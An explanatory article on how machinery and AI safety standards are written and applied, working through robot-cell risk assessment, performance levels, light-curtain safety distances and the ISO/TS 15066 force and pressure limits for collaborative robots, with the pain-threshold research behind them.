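# Safety standards for robots and AI systems: how requirements are set and whether meeting them shows that a system is safe

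## What is a normative standard?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules for a product, process or organisation, after interested parties have had the chance to agree on them. Some standards fix the size of a sheet of paper or the thread of a screw, so that products from different makers fit together. Safety standards deal with harm, and cover matters such as how a machine must stop when someone opens a gate and what warnings its handbook must contain. Industrial robots have had an international safety standard since the 1990s. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and the European committee that writes them dates from 2021.

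A company that claims conformance to a standard claims that its product, process or organisation fulfils every applicable requirement in the document. However, much of the text in a typical standard is not a requirement.

### Binding and non-binding text

The normative part of a standard is the part that a company must follow to claim conformance. The rest is informative and consists of explanation, illustration and advice. Both appear in the current standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in February 2025. Three of its nine annexes are normative. They cover safety functions, a force test for one class of robot, and the measurement of stopping time and distance. The longest annex, nineteen pages on ways to verify and validate a design, is informative. The main text requires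 verification, but the annex only contains advice on how to do it.

A requirement can also be in a different document. ISO lists 28 other standards as normative references, meaning that some or all of their content counts as requirements of the robot standard. Each reference is dated, and only the edition from that date applies. If a committee revises the standard on emergency stops, robot makers still have to meet the 2015 edition until the robotics committee changes the reference.

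Within the normative text, the verb determines whether a sentence is binding. The American robot safety standard of 2012 dealt with failures in safety controls, and the trade magazine ISHN summarised one of its conditions: "the fault shall be detected before the next safety function demand". A safety function is one whose failure would increase risk, such as stopping the robot when someone opens the gate of its enclosure. In this example, a demand occurs each time someone opens the gate. If one of the gate's two switches fails, the control system has to detect the failure before someone next opens the gate. "Shall" makes this a requirement. "Should" would make it a recommendation, which a manufacturer could disregard and still conform to the standard. "May" would make it a permission, and "can" would only state that such detection is possible.

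Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, list these verbal forms in a table where "shall" allows no deviation. Engineers at the professional association IEEE follow the same convention. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* reserves "must" for unavoidable situations, so "must" never marks a requirement, even though it sounds the strongest in ordinary English.

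Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that in a dispute, a judge or contractual partner may conclude that a manufacturer knew a standard's non-binding advice and had to follow it. They want committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggest that if it is not, it may be better to drop the passage.

### Design, performance and process

A design requirement specifies a feature that a product must have. For example, industrial robots have several operating modes, some of them for programming with a person nearby. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, an earlier edition of ISO 10218-1 required a lockable switch for choosing between these modes. An inspector can check for a switch by looking, but a design requirement ties every manufacturer to one solution. This edition was less restrictive because it also allowed other devices, such as access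 codes, if they provided an equal level of safety. An inspector can't confirm that just by looking, so someone has to judge whether a code that a whole shift may know is as safe as a key that one person carries.

A performance requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it. For example, a robot may have to stop within a given time or stay below a given speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot standard, describes speed-limit monitoring, a function that continuously checks the speed of the robot's parts against a specified limit. Checking the result requires instruments and an agreed method. An arm takes longer to stop when it is fully stretched, heavily loaded and moving fast than when it is folded and empty. A stopping time therefore means little unless the standard specifies the conditions of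 measurement, which is presumably why the annex on measuring stopping time is normative.

The American clause on faults is also a performance requirement, but it is harder to check. A tester can disconnect a wire and see whether the controller reacts, but cannot try every fault in every combination, so part of the proof has to come from analysis of the circuit.

Committees are supposed to write requirements in terms of performance rather than design where they can. The drafting rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) include this "performance principle" (ISO/IEC, 2021). Under the same rules, a requirement belongs in a standard only if someone can verify it. The two principles conflict slightly, since a design feature is usually easier to verify than a result.

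A process requirement specifies something people must do, such as carrying out and recording a risk assessment. An auditor can confirm within minutes that the record exists, is dated and follows the right headings. Checking whether the assessment missed a hazard that could injure someone is much harder, and the auditor may have to repeat much of the assessment to do it.

AI standards mix requirements on process, performance and design. The European Commission has asked for European standards in ten areas to support the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. Two of the areas, risk management and quality management, concern how a provider works. Accuracy and robustness concern what the system achieves, and logging is closer to a design feature.

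### Who writes standards, and how

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. The IEC covers electrical technology, and the two organisations share procedures and some committees. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and a third European body, ETSI, covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and experts apply to join it through their national bodies. IEEE and UL also write their own standards. UL began as an American testing laboratory and has separate arms for writing standards and testing products.

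Several of these bodies often use the same text. ISO's robotics committee prepared ISO 10218-1 in collaboration with a CEN committee, and the European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), reproduces it unchanged. The national bodies of 34 countries had until September 2025 to adopt that edition and have until March 2027 to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The United States and Canada number their national versions ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434.

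Most of the people who draft standards work for companies with a stake in the result. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the group behind the new robot standard has 160 members, most of them from industry: robot makers, integrators, accessory suppliers and end-users. She has chaired the group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. According to ISO, regulators and accident prevention bodies were also able to take part.

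Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, and the national bodies cast the formal votes. The stages below come from the shared rules of procedure of ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026). "Participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in a committee.

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee explores a subject; the item lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
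| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks; two-thirds must approve, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must supply experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group agrees on a text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks |
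| Approval | Final draft | National bodies vote again over six weeks, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office publishes within six weeks |

At both the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that passes enquiry and needs no technical change goes straight to publication. Other organisations differ in the details, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide, describes six broad stages that they all share.

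The ISO/IEC rules define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership alone judges whether consensus exists, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. The resulting standard is a negotiated text. Its limits may rest on good measurements, but enough of the participants also had to accept them.

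Developing a standard takes years. Under the 2026 rules, if a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, it lapses unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year. ISO (2021) invited comments on an enquiry draft of the robot standard's second part, dated 2020, and the finished text replaced the 2011 edition in 2025. The committee must review a new standard within five years of publication, but each time it confirms the standard, the text can stay unchanged for up to twelve more years.

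Committees can publish other kinds of document on subjects that are not ready for a full standard. A technical specification, which may contain requirements, is used when a subject is still under development or a draft standard has failed to win approval. It can be approved in a single eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority. ISO published a technical specification for robots that share space with people, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016 and moved most of its requirements into the robot standard in 2025. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority. The committee must convert it or let it lapse within six years.

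A technical report also needs only a simple majority, but it is entirely informative. It contains no requirements, so a product cannot conform to it, and nobody can check a company's claim that its product is "compliant" with one.

### The layers of machinery standards

Machinery standards come in three layers, so that each committee doesn't have to define common features such as emergency stops again. Type A standards give general principles for all machines. The relevant one here is ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one protective device, across many kinds of machine. For example, ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems, ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and ISO 14120 covers guards. Type C standards each cover one kind of machine, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots. Its Part 1 covers the robot as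 an incomplete machine, and its Part 2 covers the robot once it has a tool, a task and a place to work.

When a type C standard conflicts with a more general standard, the type C standard takes precedence for any machine designed and built to it. Specialists can therefore adapt or relax a general rule for the machine they know. If no type C standard covers a machine, its maker has only the general standards to work from and has to make many of the decisions that a committee would otherwise have made.

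### Showing conformance

Conformity assessment is the work of showing that something meets a standard. One route is self-declaration, in which the manufacturer checks its own product and signs a statement. The manufacturer knows the product best but also has the strongest interest in a favourable result. Another route is independent testing, in which an outside laboratory tests a specimen of the product. The laboratory's report is good evidence about that specimen in the configuration and conditions tested, but weaker evidence about other units from the production line or the same unit after a software update.

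In certification, an independent body reviews the evidence and states in writing that the product, process or organisation conforms to the standard. It often returns at intervals to check again. ISO does not certify anyone; separate certification bodies do, usually for a fee from the applicant. Management system standards set requirements for how an organisation works, so a certificate for one covers the organisation, not its products.

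Standards are voluntary unless something else gives them legal force. A legislature can write one into law. A car maker can put ISO 10218 into its purchase terms, which obliges the supplier to conform under the contract. A court can use a standard to judge what a careful manufacturer would have done. Under European product law, a standard can stay voluntary and still have legal effect. The European edition of ISO 10218 describes itself as "one voluntary means" of meeting the EU's machinery directive. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

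### Conformance and safety

An assessor checks whether a robot conforms to a standard by comparing it with the standard's text. Judging whether the robot is safe requires estimating how likely it is to hurt the people around it, and how badly. A robot can therefore conform to a standard and still be unsafe, or be safe without conforming.

According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required just a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She expects every robot manufacturer to have gaps to close. A robot model built unchanged through 2024 and 2025 could meet the 2011 edition in 2024 but not the new edition in 2025, even though its chance of injuring anyone stayed the same.

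Conversely, a robot can meet every requirement of Part 1 and still harm someone, because Part 1 leaves out some hazards. It covers the arm but not the hazards of welding or laser cutting that the arm may be used for, which belong to Part 2. In the European edition, a table that matches clauses to legal requirements marks noise, explosion and radiation as "Not covered".

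## How is a hazard turned into a requirement that can be checked?

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to take metal castings off a conveyor and stack them on a bench. Every half hour or so, a worker collects the stack through an opening in the fence. If the arm is moving when the worker leans in, it can strike and perhaps kill them. An inspector can't check "the robot must not hit anyone" by measurement, so engineers turn it into requirements that can be checked. This takes several steps, most of which have their own standard. For this opening, the resulting requirements are a distance in millimetres and a maximum rate of failure per hour.

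### Assessing the risk

The procedure comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, whose current edition dates from 2010. A third draft of its replacement went to ballot in July 2026, according to *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a notice from the Italian technical information service Certifico.

The designer begins by writing down the machine's limits: the space it can reach, its expected lifetime, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, includes attempts to defeat the safeguards as foreseeable misuse. At this stage the designer has to assume that the machine has no safeguards, because a planned fence might otherwise cause the designer to overlook the hazard it is supposed to control.

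Next, the designer looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life. Besides normal production, these phases include programming, clearing jams, cleaning and repair, which people often do from inside the fence. The US workplace safety regulator's manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during such work. In one of the manual's examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of an optical sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor gave the all-clear signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

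For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, whether they could get out of the way, and how probable a hazardous event is. The designer then judges whether the risk is low enough. ISO 12100's criteria for this are mostly questions that two competent designers could answer differently, such as whether the designer has considered all operating conditions and reduced the risk to the lowest practicable level.

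### Reducing the risk in a fixed order

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which designers must try to reduce a risk. They start with inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or makes it smaller. They then use safeguards, such as fences and sensors, to reduce the remaining risk. Information for use comes last and includes warnings, training and instructions to wear protective equipment.

In the casting cell, the best design change would be to put the bench out of the arm's reach and have a turntable carry the stack to the worker. This protection doesn't wear out and can't be switched off, whereas a sensor can fail and a warning only works if people read it and take the time to follow it. IFA accepts information, such as warnings, as the main remedy only in exceptional cases, where technical measures would not be economically reasonable.

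If the factory has no room for a turntable and needs the arm's full speed, the designer has to use safeguards. One option is a light curtain across the opening, which is a row of light beams between two posts that stops the robot when something blocks a beam. A light curtain would be the wrong choice if the gripper could throw a casting, because the beams wouldn't stop it. A safeguard can also create a new hazard, so the designer has to repeat the assessment after adding one.

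### How reliable must the stop be?

The worker's safety now depends on a control system, so the design falls under functional safety, whose main standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1. The 2023 edition requires the designer to specify each safety function in detail before designing the parts that carry it out. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification must contain. For the casting cell, the specification might state that a blocked beam in automatic mode triggers the function, that the robot must stop within half a second, that brakes must hold the arm up if the power fails, and that the robot may restart only after someone outside the fence has pressed a reset button.

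The specification also needs a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The usual method is a decision tree with three questions. Could the injury be irreversible? Are people near the hazard often or for long periods? Could they avoid the harm? The answers determine the level as follows.

| Possible injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
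| Reversible | Rare and brief | a | b |
| Reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Irreversible or fatal | Rare and brief | c | d |
| Irreversible or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

A blow from the arm could kill, and the arm moves too fast to dodge. IFA's example of frequent exposure is more than once every fifteen minutes, and this worker comes every half hour for a few seconds. The stop function therefore needs level d. If production speeds up and the worker has to come every ten minutes, the stop function needs level e, even though the robot and the curtain are the same.

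The designer may go down one level if a hazardous event is unlikely, but must justify and document the decision. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition no longer explains how to estimate that likelihood. The annex containing the decision tree is also informative, meaning it is not binding, and the scope of ISO 13849-1 does not specify which level a particular application needs (ISO, 2023). For robot cells, the second part of the robot standard specifies much of this in a normative annex of about twenty pages on the performance that safety functions must achieve, which leaves less to the judgement of whoever builds the cell (ISO, 2025).

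Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would leave the robot moving when it should stop, so a fault that stops the robot for no reason doesn't count. The table below gives the ranges from IFA's handbook, with the upper limit of each converted into years of continuous running. The last column shows the corresponding safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from a separate family of standards.

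| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure at the upper limit | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years | 3 |

At the upper limit of level d, a stop function fails dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous operation. If a thousand cells at that limit each ran 4,000 hours a year, they would run four million hours in total, and about four stop functions would fail dangerously each year. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person enters the cell before someone or an automatic check finds the fault.

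Nobody can test a cell for a century, so the designer calculates the failure rate from component data, adding the rates of all the parts that carry out the function. Suppose that the light curtain contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the robot's own stopping system 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the robot, so buying a more reliable curtain would make hardly any difference. The total also depends on how the function is defined. If opening a gate has to stop five drives, the designer must include the failure rates of all five.

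Each part's figure depends on the quality of its components, how well it detects its own faults, and its structure. With two independent channels, one can still stop the robot if the other fails. This only helps if the same event can't disable both, so designers score their precautions against common causes of failure, such as overheating or contamination, and need at least 65 points out of 100. According to DGUV, if reliability data are missing for the logic of certain subsystems, the designer may assume an average of ten years to a dangerous failure in each channel, but can then claim level c at most.

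The calculation covers random hardware failures. Mistakes in the specification, the circuit design or the software are present from the start, and component data does not reveal them. The standard deals with them through requirements on how people work, such as a functional safety plan, reviews and tests. It has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. Finally, the designer compares the level achieved with the level required and validates the function. Validation always includes a functional test as well as analysis.

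### The other family of standards

SILs come from IEC 61508, the basic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery, where the highest level, SIL 4, is not used because the risks don't require it.

The two families overlap a lot. ISO 13849-1 covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems as well as electrical ones. IEC 62061 covered only electrical and electronic systems until its 2021 edition, which added the other technologies. ISO 13849-1 is limited to functions that operate more than once a year, and refers designers to IEC 61508 for rarer ones, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Because both families express reliability as dangerous failures per hour, a designer can combine parts rated under each in one safety function, such as a SIL 2 controller with a performance level d light curtain.

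ISO and IEC tried to merge the machinery standards into one. About 90% of the 715 respondents to their 2012–2013 survey used ISO 13849-1. The merger project fell at least two years behind schedule amid heated argument between experts. ISO's committee abandoned it in October 2015, so robot makers still have two scales for the same property.

### How far away must the light curtain be?

A light curtain can have a perfect failure rate and still be useless if it is too close to the robot. The worker's hand would arrive before the arm had stopped. ISO 13855 covers this problem. Engineers have long known its basic formula in this form:

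S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard zone, and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the curtain detects someone until the robot stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach between two beams before the curtain detects it.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives K as 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm per second for a walking person. The designer first calculates the distance using the higher speed. If the result exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate using the lower speed, but the new distance must not be less than 500 mm.

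In the casting cell, suppose that the curtain and the controller take 0.05 seconds to respond, the robot takes 0.40 seconds to stop and the designer allows 0.05 seconds for tolerances. T is then 0.50 seconds. The curtain detects objects at least 30 mm thick, for which the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gives C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. At the higher speed, S = 2,000 × 0.50 + 128 = 1,128 mm. This is more than 500 mm, so the designer can use the walking speed:

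S = 1,600 × 0.50 + 128 = 928 mm

An inspector can now easily check the requirement by measuring the stopping time and the distance and comparing them with the calculation. Pilz notes that anyone who measures T must use the highest of ten readings, not their average.

Suppose the factory switches to heavier castings and the robot takes 0.60 seconds to stop. T rises to 0.70 seconds and S to 1,248 mm. If the curtain stays where it is, it is 320 mm too close, and a worker approaching at the assumed speed can reach the hazard zone 0.2 seconds before the arm stops. Faster programs and worn brakes can have the same effect. Someone has to notice the problem even though the curtain still works and its performance level hasn't changed. The factory can then move the curtain back or slow the robot down.

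The 2024 edition replaced C with two terms, so the formula is now S = K × T + D + Z. D, written D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard, is the furthest a person can reach over, through or under the curtain before it responds. The reach through the curtain is the old C. *Orthogonal (right-angled) approach*, from the sensor maker Leuze, defines it as how far you can stretch your hand between two beams. Z covers additional factors such as measurement errors, which matter more for cameras and laser scanners than for simple curtains.

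DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) shows how much these terms can matter. In its example, a camera system above an industrial robot monitors the space around it, and T is 0.3 seconds. If the system can detect objects 55 mm thick, the edge of the monitored space must be 973 mm from the hazard zone. If it can only detect objects 70 mm thick, the distance is 1,450 mm, which adds nearly half a metre on every side of the robot. The standard treats the finer system as able to detect an arm from the elbow up, so only a forearm can get through unnoticed. With the coarser system, the designer must allow for a whole outstretched arm, or 850 mm.

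The distance also creates a hazard, because a gap of 928 mm is wide enough to stand in. A worker who has walked through the curtain no longer blocks any beams, and a colleague who doesn't see them could press reset. The current edition, ISO (2024), therefore requires the designer to check whether a whole person fits into the space. If so, the cell needs further protection against a restart, and the reset button must be out of reach of anyone inside.

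These distances are for people aged 14 and over who walk or reach, and ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard. ISO describes the approach speeds as proven in practice, but someone running at 3 metres per second would cover the 928 mm in about 0.3 seconds. The robot in the first example needs half a second to stop, so it would still be moving when the runner arrived, even though the factory would conform to the standard.

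### What changed in 2025

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the robot standard's first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

Much of the work went into stating requirements that the old edition only implied. Nelson Shea gives the example of a robot lifting and swinging a heavy part, which puts large forces on its own arm. The 2011 edition never specified a safety factor for this. She knows of no case where the omission caused a problem, since a robot that couldn't bear its load wouldn't work. In her view, the benefit is that a claim of conformance now means the same thing from every manufacturer. That makes products easier to compare, but it doesn't imply that the new text will prevent injuries.

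The revision also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements. For Class I robots, the manufacturer must use a prescribed test to determine the maximum force the arm can exert. The classes presumably exist so that a small, weak arm doesn't need the same controls as one that can lift a car door.

The robot standard now also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, whereas ISO 13849-1 doesn't cover IT security. In the casting cell, someone who got into the robot's controller over the network could raise its speed limit. The arm would then take longer to stop, and the curtain would be too close even though nobody had touched it. OSHA recommends comparing checksums as a simple check. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from the safety settings, so a different code shows that someone has changed them since the last inspection.

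ISO put most of what it took from ISO/TS 15066, including the requirements on contact force, into Part 2. It also avoided the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for arms they sell as safe to work beside. In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless when its gripper is empty can kill someone when it is holding a knife.

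### Who is responsible for what

Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the manufacturer doesn't know whether the arm will hold a paintbrush or a saw, or where people will stand. Part 2 applies to the robot application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the program, and to the robot cell, which is the application plus its safeguards. The company that assembles the cell is called the integrator.

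The standard doesn't give integrators a full list of hazards. ISO considers such a list impossible because there are too many kinds of application, and even similar ones can carry different risks. In its example, a robot that handles a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous than one that handles a large box of paper tissues, even though the bolt is lighter.

In the casting cell, the manufacturer measures the arm's stopping time and distance by the method in Part 1, builds in the safety functions and describes them in the handbook. The integrator takes the stopping time for the actual load and speed, adds the response times of the curtain and the controller, calculates how far the curtain must be from the hazard, and checks the finished cell. The integrator also has to write a handbook for the whole cell. If the manufacturer's figures are for a lighter load, or the integrator copies them without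 checking the conditions they apply to, the curtain will be at the wrong distance.

After that, the employer has to keep the cell as the integrator left it. OSHA advises employers to require conformance with the robot standard in the integrator's contract and to verify it before the cell starts up. They should then check periodically that the robot still stops as quickly as before and that the safety distances are still right. If a factory puts heavier castings on the conveyor without repeating these checks, the robot may take longer to stop, and workers may not realize that the light curtain no longer protects them.

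Many factories buy a robot and build the cell themselves. Nelson Shea warns that they may not think Part 2 applies to them, but it does, because its requirements apply to whoever does the integration. OSHA takes the same view of employers who integrate their own systems. Such a factory may have a certificate for the robot and assume the safety work is done, even though nobody has assessed the cell.

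Another accident in OSHA's manual shows how a cell can be dangerous even if the robot itself has no fault. A worker entered the robot's space while it was handling material automatically, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post, which the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA suggests two possible causes: the fencing let someone in without stopping the robot, and the post stood where it created a crushing hazard. Part 2 would cover both.

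## How do standards decide how hard a robot may touch a person?

In the casting cell, the light curtain has to stop the arm before it reaches anyone. Some factory robots are instead meant to work at the same bench as people, where contact can happen at any time. Under an ISO method called power and force limiting, these robots may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below limits that depend on the part of the body.

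The limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. Many of the numbers come from tests in which researchers pressed a metal probe into volunteers until it hurt, and much of the research behind the limits is public.

### Limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066 divides the body into twelve regions. The table shows six of them, with values that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces from the specification. Effective mass is the mass a robot has to push when it hits a region.

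| Region | Force limit (N) | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 4.4 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 4.4 | 75 |
| Chest | 140 | 40 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 40 | 10 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 0.6 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 75 | 50 |

The force limit depends on the type of contact. In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In a brief impact, the body part can move away, and the limit is usually twice as high. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 newtons (N) for the first half second and 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object, after that.

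The same force does more harm through the corner of a gripper than through a padded surface, so the specification also limits pressure at 29 points on the body. According to DGUV (2019), assessors use pressure limits for semi-sharp robot surfaces and force limits for blunt ones.

The criterion is the onset of pain, when a feeling of pressure turns into pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for choosing pain over injury. Accurate data on mild injuries doesn't exist, partly because it is hard to justify injuring volunteers to get it. Pain also starts before injury, so a contact that doesn't hurt shouldn't injure anyone. The choice still involves a value judgement. During work on the limits, KAN's newsletter, KANBrief (2014), asked when an injury is so minor that its consequences are negligible.

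Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, puts the "pain onset" limit at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds. Three-quarters of people therefore already feel some pain at the limit, which makes it less strict than the term suggests.

The limits appear to have stayed the same when ISO moved them into Part 2 of the robot standard in 2025. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, states this, and *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses 140 N as the new edition's limit in a clamping test, which matches the 2016 value for the hand. InMotion also describes the rules around the limits as now binding, which is only partly right. Part 2 has normative clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying biomechanical limits, but ISO put the numbers in an informative annex, so an integrator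 could in principle justify other figures.

The numerical limits may change. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project, begun in June 2025, to replace the 2016 specification with a document on biomechanical thresholds and data.

### From a force to a speed

An integrator can't directly set how hard a robot will hit someone, but can set how fast it moves. ISO/TS 15066 has a formula for brief impacts that converts a force limit into a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the body's soft tissue. When the tissue is most compressed, the spring holds all the energy of the relative motion:

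½μv² = F² / 2k

Here v is the speed at which the two approach each other, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass, μ, combines the mass of the body part, m<sub>H</sub>, with that of the robot, m<sub>R</sub>. Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m<sub>H</sub> + 1/m<sub>R</sub>)

For m<sub>R</sub>, the specification takes half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of the tool and workpiece. Suppose that an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, so that m<sub>R</sub> is 12 kg. If it hits a hand, μ is 0.571 kg. The limit for a brief impact is 280 N, so the permitted speed is:

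v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

If it hits a chest, the force limit is the same but μ is 9.23 kg:

v = 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s

The chest is three times softer than the hand, which on its own would allow a higher speed, but it has to absorb much more energy because the trunk behind it keeps it almost still, while a hand gets knocked aside. Payload matters more for the chest for the same reason. If the robot carries 10 kg instead of 2 kg, the permitted speed for the hand barely changes, at 1.34 m/s, but for the chest it drops to 0.48 m/s. An integrator whose robot could hit either has to use the lower speed.

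The calculation for the hand assumes that the hand is free to move. A hand resting on a bench can't recoil, so μ becomes the robot's full 12 kg. The force then reaches 280 N at only 0.30 m/s, and the robot must also reduce it to 140 N or less within half a second. Moving a bench can therefore affect the safe speed more than changing which body part the robot might hit.

Engineers often complain that the formula makes robots too slow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises two of its assumptions as too cautious. The formula assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart, and that half the arm's moving mass takes part in the collision. The mass that actually takes part depends on the arm's posture and direction of movement, and Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe how to calculate it. The formula also treats human tissue as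 a simple spring, although real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs energy. Other researchers have found that the spring model still estimates peak force well.

### Where the limits came from

Germany's accident insurers paid for much of the research. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its institute IFA began by searching the literature and databases for injuries caused by mechanical force. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* attributes the older limits to such literature and to "random laboratory tests".

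The University of Mainz then measured the pain thresholds of 100 people between 2011 and 2014. As DGUV's *Mechanische Beanspruchungsgrenzen des Menschen (Schmerzschwellen)* (2015) describes, the researchers held each body part in place in a test stand, and the volunteers pressed a button when they felt pain. The pressure limits are based on these data. Before the tests began, Ottersbach and Huelke (2010) expected the contents of ISO/TS 15066 to move into the robot standard within three years, but the move took fifteen years.

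The force limits have weaker support. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls them preliminary because the values for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces are still estimates from the literature.

Behrens and colleagues also cast doubt on the Mainz pressures. They tested eleven people with the same kind of probe, and the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data and 49 N/cm² in theirs. The Mainz team had reported a force of only 36 N at that point, which is hard to reconcile with such a high pressure on a probe with a face of nearly 2 cm². But Behrens and colleagues had a small sample, and they had to estimate the pressure where their sensor film didn't cover the probe's edges.

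A larger study from South Korea supports the lower values. Park and colleagues pressed a probe of the same size into 90 men aged 20 to 50, at 15 points on the body. The average threshold ranged from 65 N/cm² just below the crook of the elbow to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. At all 14 points other than the back of the hand, the 75th percentile was below ISO's pressure limit. On the abdomen, for example, it was 91 N/cm², compared with a limit of 140 N/cm².

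### How the force limits compare with pain

To replace the preliminary limits, Behrens and colleagues recruited 112 men and women of working age. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that slowly pushed a probe into the volunteer's body until the volunteer released it with a switch. To test impacts, a pendulum struck the same point at increasing speeds until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they wouldn't tense up before a blow. In the main groups, no point was tested on more than 41 people.

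Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested clamping on 40 men in their twenties. The researchers kept pressing after each volunteer first felt pain, until he could bear no more. The table compares the two sets of results with ISO's limits. All values are forces in newtons for clamping with a blunt probe, and the measured values are 75th percentiles.

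| Point on the body | ISO limit | Pain onset, men and women (Behrens) | Pain onset, young men (Han) | Maximum bearable pain, young men (Han) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 112 | 414 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 31 | 111 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 50 | 235 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 32 | 141 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 90 | 67 | 174 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 103 | 438 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 85 | 254 |

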